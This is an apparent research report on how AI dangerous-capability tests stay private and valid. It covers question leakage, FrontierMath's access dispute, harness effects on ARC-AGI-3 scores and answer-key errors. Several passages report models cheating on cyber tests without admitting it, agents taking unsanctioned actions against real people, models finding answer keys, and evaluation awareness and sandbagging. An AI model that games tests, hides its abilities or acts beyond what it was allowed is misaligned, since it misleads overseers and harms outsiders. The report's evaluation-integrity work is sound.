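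People can also leak questions. In November 2024 AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations, and anyone who wrote one would know its answers. In a joint test with CAISI or another institute, staff at a second organisation may also see the questions.

### What AISI proposed in 2024

In October 2024 AISI gave non-logging guarantees as an example of how testers could protect the integrity of their tests. In these guarantees, a developer promises not to store the prompts and outputs from a test. AISI did not say which companies had agreed to this or how a tester could check that they complied.

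A company could promise never to train on test questions and still store them for a month to look for misuse, or promise not to store them and still let employees watch the test live. A ban on training might be enough for a tester worried about contamination. A tester worried that staff will study the questions' style and tune the model to it needs a promise that also covers reading and storage.

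Companies have a good reason to want logs, because without them a developer would have trouble noticing if an evaluator misused its model. AISI asks for "helpful only" versions of models, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch safeguards off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help carry out a cyberattack.

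Logs also help developers find accidents. To find cases in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake, Anthropic had its Claude model review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an earlier scan. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Under a strict no-logging rule, the developer would have to rely on testers to search their own logs.

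AISI divided its staff into groups with different levels of access. Each group has a list of named members, who see only what they need for their work. AISI also gives a code name to each main AI company and to each test of an unreleased model, so that someone who overhears a conversation or sees a message may not learn whose model AISI is testing. These measures mainly protect the companies' commercial secrets, but limiting access to test files also protects the questions.

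AISI had not settled how much to show a company after a test. A company told that its model has a dangerous ability will want evidence, and the most convincing kind is a transcript, which contains the question. One solution would be to show the company a few questions in full and never use them again.

Companies already give AISI a great deal of private information. AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI provided details of their safeguards and tools that they had not made public. AISI also wants developers to share the results of their own tests, so that it can calibrate its results against them. A developer that does so may reasonably expect to see some of AISI's results in return.

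### Who holds the questions and who holds the model

A test is easier to keep private if testers run the model on their own machines, which is possible with an open-weight model. The questions can then stay on those machines, unless an agent with internet access sends them elsewhere.

For a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the trained parameters, or weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that deep access could make it easier to tamper with a model, reverse-engineer it or steal its weights. Even with partial access, evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words. Charnock and colleagues recommend controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, and records of who connected and what they did. These measures protect the developer's secrets but do not hide the tester's questions from the developer.

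A secure enclave could protect both the test questions and the model's weights. It is a sealed part of a computer's hardware, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. Typically, the tester and the developer first agree on a program that will run the test. The enclave then produces a signed statement, backed by the chip's manufacturer, showing that it is running that program. The developer sends in encrypted weights, the tester sends in encrypted questions, and the program decrypts both inside the enclave. The program releases only the outputs the two sides agreed on.

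The choice of outputs determines what each side can check. If only a final score comes out, the tester cannot check whether the model misunderstood a question or found an answer by cheating. If the full transcripts go to the tester alone, the tester can check both, but the developer can't see whether someone is misusing its model. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the agreed program.

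Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that tools of this kind must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. The difficulty of operating them is a serious problem when testers have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would leave little time to set up an enclave and inspect its program.

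| Arrangement | Where the questions go | What the tester must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface, with a non-logging guarantee | Developer's servers | The developer's promise | That the tester won't misuse its access |
| Tester runs an open-weight model | Tester's machines | Its own security | Nothing further, because the weights are public |
| Tester runs a closed model | Tester's machines | Its own security | The tester's security against theft |
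| Secure enclave | Sealed hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the shared program | The chip's manufacturer and the shared program |
| Developer holds the test | Developer's files | That the developer won't train on it | Little, because the developer controls the model and has the questions |

The last arrangement gives the tester the least protection. Meta and the developers of Beam used it when they ran other organisations' biology tests on their own models.

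### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The best-known dispute over a developer's access to private questions concerns FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. The news site Ars Technica reported at the time that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. Epoch AI had said that other leading models scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

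OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement, and did not then explain how much of the test OpenAI could see. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing this.

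Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the material. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. Epoch AI was also finalising a holdout set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the problem statements for this set but not the solutions, so Besiroglu's earlier description of the set as unseen by OpenAI was too strong.

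Withholding only the solutions puts OpenAI in roughly the same position as any developer whose model takes a private test through the developer's own interface. The company has the questions and could pay experts to answer them, but it would have to do so deliberately.

By the time GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* compare two models' results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with their results on the rest.

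| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The gap in the first row is what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on its solutions, but it is also small enough to be chance. With only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points. The Tier 4 gap is in the opposite direction, probably because the held-out problems happen to be easier. Epoch AI says neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant. These scores are no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but the test is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

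Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its usual software had trouble with timeouts. OpenAI's servers must therefore have received the statements of all 20 Tier 4 problems held out from the company, although not the solutions.

Epoch AI's holdout set would have been more useful if the public had known from the start which problems OpenAI had. The damage in January 2025 came largely from people learning that OpenAI had access to a test they thought was private from every AI company. A government tester could avoid the same embarrassment by stating with each score whether the developer had already seen any of the questions.

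### Answers a model finds during the test

Even if a developer keeps all its promises, a model may still get the answers while taking the test. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. It affects agents most, because they can run commands and often search the internet.

Public questions are the easiest to look up. In late 2025 CAISI described the problem on the website of its parent body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), citing a Scale AI study in which models used search tools to find answers to the benchmark questions they were solving. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop could have come from losing legitimate reference material on the site, but 15% may also understate the effect, because the models could still have found copies of the questions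 elsewhere.

Private questions are much harder to look up. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* treats web search as legitimate on its benchmark because models can read mathematics papers but can't find the problems online. However, a model that types part of a private question into a search engine leaks that part to the search company, which may have no agreement with the tester.

Keeping questions private doesn't help if the tester leaves a file containing the answer where the model can reach it. CAISI describes agents that found information about later versions of the software they were fixing in the project's own records during SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw models gain access to the existing answer used to check their work.

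CAISI's definition covers any solution that the tester did not intend, whether or not the instructions ruled it out. This makes sense for measuring ability, because a looked-up answer inflates the score even if the model had no reason to think looking it up was wrong. CAISI adds that such loopholes make comparisons between models unfair by penalising those that stick to what the tester meant.

According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model that AISI checked in July 2026 tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. AISI used another AI model to detect these attempts and treats the results as minimum figures, because the detector can miss cases. Asking the models could not replace the detector, because they did not consistently admit to cheating.

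AISI staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes capability results. To the best of the institute's knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised a reported score. This is reassuring, but the check depends on reviewers recognising shortcuts. Reading by hand also slows testing, which is a problem when the tester has only a few days with a model.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in July 2026. One agent left public messages that later agents working on the same challenge found and used, so separate attempts at a test item may not be independent. An agent with internet access can also find answers online and leak private test material.

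AISI had given the models internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. After the incident, it said it would require a reason for internet access in each test instead of granting it by default. It also promised monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and extra checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. On 1 October 2026, two months after the incident, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

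### Replacing exposed items

No arrangement is completely secure, so a tester has to assume that some questions will leak. Suppose each model test has a 2% chance of exposing the question set, and the tester uses the same set on 30 models. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the 2% risk instead applies once to each company, and the 30 models come from six companies, the chance is about 11%. If a company that protects the questions once will do so every time, choosing trustworthy developers matters more than limiting the number of tests.

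Testers will rarely know when questions have leaked. A developer may store them by mistake without noticing, and a new model's higher score could simply mean that the model is better. Replacing some questions on a fixed schedule is safer than waiting for proof, which would mean using exposed questions for a long time.

Replacing questions takes a lot of work. AISI says that building its test suites took thousands of hours. When Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, only about 57% of their draft problems reached the final test. At that rate, a tester that replaced a third of its 600 questions each year would need about 350 drafts to get 200 usable ones. If each draft took an expert five hours to write and check, that would be 1,750 hours a year, or roughly one person's full-time work. Simulated computer networks would probably take longer to replace.

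New items also make it harder to compare models over time. If the new questions are slightly easier, a newer model will seem to have improved more than it has. The tester can run older models on the new items to measure the difference, but developers eventually withdraw old models. Replacing only a third of a 600-item test each year leaves 400 items in common, which is enough to compare one year with the next, although those items are also the most exposed.

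A tester could expose fewer questions by using most of them for routine tests and keeping a reserve for the rare cases in which a score would trigger a serious decision. If the tester had split the questions at random, a much higher score on the routine set than on the reserve would be a sign, as with AgentHarm's public items, that the routine questions needed replacing. Each use of the reserve through a developer's interface would expose it too, so the tester would have to save it for the models whose results matter most.

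## Whether scores from a public harness and private questions are valid

A tester who hides every question from developers can still misinterpret a score of 60%. Specialists in educational and psychological testing call this the problem of validity and studied it for decades before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities.

### What validity means

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score for a particular use. Three American professional bodies, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published the Standards together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

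Under this definition, a test is valid only for a particular conclusion drawn from its scores. Suppose a model scores 60% on a private biology test. One tester might conclude that the model would get about 60% of similar questions right, while another might conclude that it could guide a novice through laboratory work. The second conclusion needs much more evidence.

The psychologist Samuel Messick adds, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), that a score depends on the test takers and the setting as well as the questions. He writes that a score can mislead because the test leaves out important parts of the ability, or because the score partly reflects something else, which can push it up or down. For example, a science test written in dense prose is unfairly hard for weak readers, and a reading test is unfairly easy for anyone who already knows the passage. A model that has memorised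 test questions has the same advantage as someone who already knows the passage.

Michael Kane, another testing specialist, turned this thinking into a procedure in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) and developed it in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester writes out each step from the answers to the conclusion, lists the assumptions behind it, and checks whether they are plausible. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's method, advises testers to focus on the most questionable assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the method to machine learning and notes that broader conclusions need stronger assumptions and more evidence.

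AI researchers often don't establish that their evaluations are valid. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI evaluations, whose reviewers included AISI researchers. The reviewers found that papers often failed to define their concepts and made claims that went beyond the evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports Bean and colleagues' finding that more than half of the benchmarks they examined relied on a contested definition or none at all. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what their creators claimed.

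The claim that scores stay valid when a tester publishes the harness and hides the questions needs four premises:

1. Running every model on the same harness makes the scores comparable.
2. Publishing the harness does not help developers or models distort the scores.
3. The hidden questions have correct answers and represent the ability that the tester wants to measure.
4. When a model scores differently on public and hidden questions, the cause is its exposure to the public ones.

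### One model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player must explore each game to work out its rules and goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, publishes its testing code and some of the games, and scores models on games it does not publish. AISI divides public from private material in much the same way.

In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting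 for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These percentages compare the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed, and are not shares of games won. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better runs were also cheaper, at $18,817 for the 99.9% score compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% score.

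On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that loses its private reasoning between moves has less to work with than one that puts everything in its notes. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

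Whether the Standard harness is unfairly hard, in Messick's sense, depends on whether keeping useful notes is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games on the minimal interface. OpenAI replies that its customers use the model with both settings on. Messick warned that such disputes are hard to settle. In his example, skill in explaining mathematics is a distraction if a test measures mathematical knowledge, but part of the ability if it measures the broader power to use mathematics. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels.

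The higher score matters more for testing dangerous capabilities, because someone planning an attack would use whatever settings worked best. For that purpose, a tester with only the Standard harness would have scored Astra 37 points too low. The lower score is more useful for tracking progress, as long as older models ran on the same harness.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%.

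Even those two figures are comparable only if the Standard harness lowers both models' scores by the same amount, and it may not. The extra features added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 37 points to Astra's on the unpublished ones. A model trained to write good notes might lose very few points on the Standard harness, and it would then look stronger relative to Astra than it does in ordinary use.

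The same problem applies to Inspect, since two institutes that use it can still choose different prompts, tools and limits. Angulo and colleagues describe a score as the joint product of the model, the harness, the effort put into elicitation, the questions sampled and any contamination. Sharing a harness holds only one of these five constant, and only if the institutes also share its settings. Even then, the settings may suit one model better than another. The first premise therefore holds for narrow claims about how models perform under one fixed set-up, but not for claims about the most each model can do.

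### What a public harness gives away

The argument for publishing a harness resembles a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. On this view, the questions serve as the key, so a tester can publish its software as long as it keeps them private.

A public harness lets outsiders look for faults. OpenAI studied ARC Prize's harness and game logs, tried other settings on the public games, and showed how much they mattered, without needing the unpublished games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize could check the effect on its own unpublished games, and its results for Astra confirmed that harness features of this kind matter a great deal. If ARC Prize had kept the harness secret, OpenAI would have had much less chance of finding out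 why the score was surprisingly low.

Private questions protect a test less well than a secret key protects a cipher. A key is random, so learning an old one does not help anyone guess the next, and it is easy to replace. Test questions share a subject, a format and a style, so old ones can help people predict new ones, and experts need hours to write each one. When a tester uses a developer's interface, the harness also sends the questions to the developer, which has the most reason to want them.

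Developers can also use a published harness to train models for a test's format. Epoch AI publishes the complete prompt for its mathematics test in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The prompt names the two tools, requires the model to submit its answer as a Python function, and sets a limit of one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). A model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message. A developer could write thousands of mathematics problems in this format and train a model on them without seeing any of Epoch AI's private problems.

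Some of that practice would make the score more accurate, since a model that loses marks by running out of tokens may know more mathematics than its score suggests. But it would also let the model score higher than an equally able one that had not practised. On a dangerous-capability test, where a developer may prefer a low score, practice could instead teach the model to fail in the published format. Doshi and Stickland's unlearning experiments show how this could happen without bad faith, since the models failed the standard test but kept most of the knowledge.

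Testers can reduce this risk without hiding the harness by keeping the solver, including its opening prompt and tools, private and changing it from run to run. Outsiders can then no longer repeat the test under the same conditions, though a tester could publish the old prompts after replacing them.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately hiding an ability. A public harness such as Inspect could make tests easier to recognise, because its code and documentation are on the open web, where crawlers can collect them for training data.

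In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers were looking for signs that AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. They built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the users and computer system that the tested model interacts with. They found that Petri's simulations were often unrealistic, so they added a layer that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

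The researchers compared the simulated conversations with real ones from records of AISI's own staff working with Claude Code. An AI model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers ran the same tasks through their simulation so that both sets of conversations covered the same kinds of work. They then showed models pairs of conversations and asked which one was more likely to come from a test.

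On these ordinary tasks, most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, got 62%. All the models in this part of the study came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the new simulation less like a test than the original Petri 74% of the time.

Models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, which gave them a chance to undermine safety research. Their written reasoning often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the work was. Souly and colleagues therefore separate two sources of suspicion, an unrealistic environment and an unusual task. Better software can make the environment realistic, but a request to retrain an AI company's next model would still look unusual.

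Some models also suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 12.7% when it did not. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 36.3% and 26.5%. In many of these cases, the model went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its full reasoning. After checking flagged transcripts by hand, Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any model, though they accept that a model might sabotage only when confident it would not be caught.

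These results provide little evidence about whether publishing a harness makes it easier for models to recognise. Petri is public and models found it more test-like, but Souly and colleagues attribute this to suspiciously convenient invented tools and replies that looked fake. They did not find that models remembered Petri from training. To isolate the effect of publication, a tester could release a harness and compare models trained before the release with models trained after it, though differences in general ability between the two groups would complicate the result.

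Their use of real conversations provides a control, which AI testing often lacks. In July 2025 AISI researchers criticised studies of AI scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users, for relying on anecdotes and having no control conditions, Transformer reported. Without real conversations, a model that labelled everything a test would seem to have excellent judgement.

Hiding the harness would not stop a model from detecting a test in other ways. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, for example, the OpenClaw agent worked out who was testing it. A model that receives hundreds of difficult biology questions in a row could also guess that it is taking a test without having read Inspect's documentation.

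On this evidence, publishing the harness is the better choice. Harness settings changed ARC-AGI-3 scores by 25 and 37 points, and outside scrutiny helped to expose the effect. AISI's study gives no comparable sign of harm from publication, though it was not designed to test for it. Publication is riskier for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of knowledge, because a model that recognises a behaviour test could act differently. The exception is a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which could also change its answers on a knowledge test.

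### Errors in questions that outsiders cannot read

A private test can be secure and still contain many errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, after human checks, it released a new version that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12.

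Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. The test had been in use since late 2024, and developers had quoted its scores in announcements. But only 12 of the 338 problems in the new version are public, so a mathematician who suspected errors could check very few of the answers. OpenAI, whose models took the test, had many of the solutions and could find errors more easily than independent researchers.

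A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because the harness marks a correct answer as incorrect. Let *p* be the share of items that a model answers correctly and *e* the share of items with a wrong key. If a correct answer never matches a wrong key, the observed score is p(1 − e). A model that gets 60% of the answers right would score only 40% on a test with a wrong key for one item in three. If a score of 50% on a dangerous-capability test triggered extra safeguards, they would not be applied to that model.

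FrontierMath scores rose after the correction, while the rankings of models stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on Backlist, which collects posts about AI. This makes sense if the errors lowered every model's score by a similar proportion. The old scores therefore did not badly mislead people who used them to compare models, but they were less reliable for judging what a model could do.

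Public tests have errors too. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and automatic tests check each fix. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping 500. In 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

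That figure is not comparable with Epoch AI's 42%, because OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for its model, which are more likely to be faulty. The faulty problems make up at least about 16% of all 500, since the other 362 were not audited. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page for *SWE-bench Verified*.

The most common fault was an automatic test that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix with any other name would fail. A model could pass by guessing the name or by remembering the original fix, which is public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers thought almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a detail from the software's later release notes.

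Test items with wrong answer keys can reward models that have memorised the key, so they can also help detect memorisation. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as a private key, the key has probably leaked, because a model working independently would rarely make those exact mistakes. A tester that finds a wrong key could exclude the item from the score but still check which models give the keyed answer.

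OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind, and then audited that as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An automated review checked by a researcher put the figure at 27.4%, while a review of each suspicious task by five engineers put it at 34.1%. The difference suggests that whether a task counts as broken is partly a matter of judgement.

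| Test | Who could read the items | What the auditor checked | Share with serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for many; 12 items are public | The whole test | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | 138 hard items out of 500 | 59.4% of those checked, or at least 16% of the test |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | Anyone | Automatic screening of 731 items, then closer review of 286 | 27–34% |

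The best models pass 80.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%. The models must be passing some broken tasks, partly because some automatic tests accept incomplete fixes. Errors can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the formula p(1 − e) covers only the cases where a wrong key lowers the score.

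Publishing test questions lets anyone audit them and lets others dispute the audit. Readers can check the function-name example themselves, for instance. But publication doesn't guarantee that the questions are correct, and SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. SWE-Bench Pro also draws on private code, but OpenAI audited only the public tasks. When a test is fully private, the public learns of errors only if the owner looks for them and discloses what it finds, as Epoch AI did.

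AI models have made audits cheaper, which helps owners of private tests most. But a government tester that wants to keep its answers from AI companies would have to audit with an open-weight model, which may be weaker.

AISI's trial rounds should remove many ambiguities from its questions, but they did not prevent the disagreements over how to mark the petunia task. Many faults survived expert vetting in FrontierMath, so a large private set of biology questions probably has some too.

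### Whether the hidden questions represent the ability

A test can be too narrow even if every answer in its key is correct. A person trying to cause harm may need practical help over several weeks, and separate questions like those in AISI's biology set measure that kind of help poorly. Outsiders who cannot see the questions also can't tell how much weight each topic gets.

Testing specialists look for two kinds of evidence that scores are valid. Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. For two benchmarks said to measure the same thing, it tests whether assuming one shared ability improves predictions of which items a model gets right.

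A government tester could do the same with its private set and a public test such as WMDP. Agreement alone would prove little, because stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything. If scores on a private biology test correlated as closely with scores on a mathematics test as with scores on another biology test, the private test would mostly be measuring general ability. Checking for this requires item-level results from many models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that benchmark creators provide too little of this evidence to support their interpretations of scores, and testers with private questions have the strongest reason to withhold it.

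### Reading a gap between public and private scores

Testers often treat a gap between scores on public and private items as a sign of contamination. Several such comparisons exist, but their results all have other possible explanations.

| Comparison | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k against the newly written GSM1k | Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems; leading models barely differed | Developers may have trained on similar problems |
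| WMDP biology against 122 withheld questions | Scores were close | The test was new, so models had little chance to train on it |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro | 52% where OpenAI had the solutions, 42% where it did not | Chance; answer errors that Epoch AI had not yet corrected |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% on the public games, 7.8% as the official score | The official games may be harder |

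Chance alone can produce a large gap on tests of the usual size. Suppose a model gets 72 of 100 public items right and 60 of 100 private ones. The gap is 12 points. Its standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 points.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 13 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from −1 to 25 points. A tester could not rule out that the two sets are equally hard and the model has seen neither. With 300 items in each set, the margin would shrink to about 7.5 points and the same gap would be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the tester would need about 240 items in each set.

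This calculation doesn't account for any difference in difficulty between the public and private items. To estimate that difference, the tester could run an older model that finished training before the public items came out. If it scored 50% on the public items and 45% on the private ones, that would suggest the private set is harder by about 5 points. Subtracting this leaves a gap of 7 points to explain. But the older model's scores are uncertain too, and if the four scores are independent, the margin of error grows to about 19 points. The real margin would be somewhat smaller, because models tend to miss the same items. Running several older models would also help.

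Wrong answer keys could explain the whole gap between the public and private scores. A model that truly answers 72% of items correctly would score 60% on a private set if one answer key in six were wrong, since 0.72 × 5/6 = 0.60. Epoch AI's review flagged fatal errors at twice that rate. A private set may well contain more errors than a public one, because fewer people have had the chance to find and fix them. A tester that did not audit its answer keys could wrongly accuse a developer of contamination.

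Running the harness differently on the two sets can also create a gap between public and private scores. A developer might report its model's score on public items with its best settings, while a government tester runs the private items with a standard set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, that difference would have lowered Astra's score by 37 points even without contamination.

This matters for government assessments of foreign models, such as AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3. If a foreign model compares well with its rivals on public benchmarks and poorly on unpublished government tests, contamination is one explanation. Or the government tests may be harder or cover different skills, or the testers may be better at getting good results from the American models. CAISI and AISI can separate these explanations more easily for an open-weight model, because they can change its settings, train it further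 and test it as often as they like.

On a dangerous-capability test, a higher score on the private items than on the public ones may also be suspicious. If a developer has trained a model to refuse or fail the public items, the model will do better on private ones written in a different style. A score of 60% on the public items and 72% on the private ones should worry a tester at least as much as the reverse, though either gap is within the margin of error for sets of 100.

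A small gap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because contamination can raise both scores, as it did on MuSR. The fourth premise therefore holds only when the tester has enough items, has checked the answer keys, ran both sets with the same settings, and measured their difficulty with models that could not have seen either set. A government tester can meet the last condition only if it keeps access to older models. This gives it good reason to ask developers not to withdraw them, or to build its reference group from open-weight models that it can store itself.

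## How outsiders can check a test they cannot read

Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems only because it could read all of them. Someone outside a government institute who doubts a private test has only the published software and whatever else the tester discloses.

### What a public harness lets outsiders verify

Anyone can read the code of a public harness to learn how it builds a prompt, runs the model's tools and marks an answer. They can also run it on items they write themselves. They would see, for example, how Inspect's simplest scorer can pass a wrong answer to the cupboard item, and could then ask whether AISI uses that scorer on its private items.

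Outsiders could not tell from the code alone how a test was run, because the tester can run a public harness with a private solver or change its own copy. A log's header would show the settings, but the log is an ordinary file that the tester could edit. The table lists what an outsider might want to know and what other evidence could help.

| Outsider's question | What the public harness shows | Other evidence that could help |
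|---|---|---|
| Does the software mark answers correctly? | Outsiders can test it with their own items | Comparison with human marking |
| Which settings did the tester use? | Only the options available | A log header or a detailed report |
| Are the questions and answer keys sound? | Nothing | Review by cleared experts; item-by-item statistics |
| Do the items cover the ability? | Nothing | Review by cleared experts; example items |
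| Did the tester choose or change items to suit the result? | Nothing | A plan or commitment made before the test |
| Did the reported run take place? | Nothing | A second institute that runs the model itself |

### A fuller report with an example item

The easiest of these is a more informative written report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Readers give a company's report full, half or no credit on each of 28 criteria, depending on whether it explains such things as the number of test items, how graders worked, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, and how well human experts did on the same test.

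One criterion calls for at least one example question with a sample answer, though the tester may black out the dangerous parts. In an invented illustration, McCaslin and colleagues hide the name of a virus and about 600 words of laboratory steps, but show the four things that a good answer must contain. Readers can still see that a good answer must be a long, detailed procedure, which is much harder than recalling a fact. For full credit, the report must also state whether the example is typical. In the illustration, the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

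Publishing an example uses up one test item. The tester could also choose its best item to publish, but drawing the example at random would prevent that.

McCaslin and colleagues do not penalise a report for leaving out sensitive details if the evaluator shares them with an independent party, which then confirms this in the report. They suggest an AI safety institute as the independent party. This works when a company is the tester, but AISI would need another institute or a panel of outside experts to vouch for its own tests.

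STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A badly flawed test could get full marks if its owner described it thoroughly, although that description would also make the flaws easier to spot.

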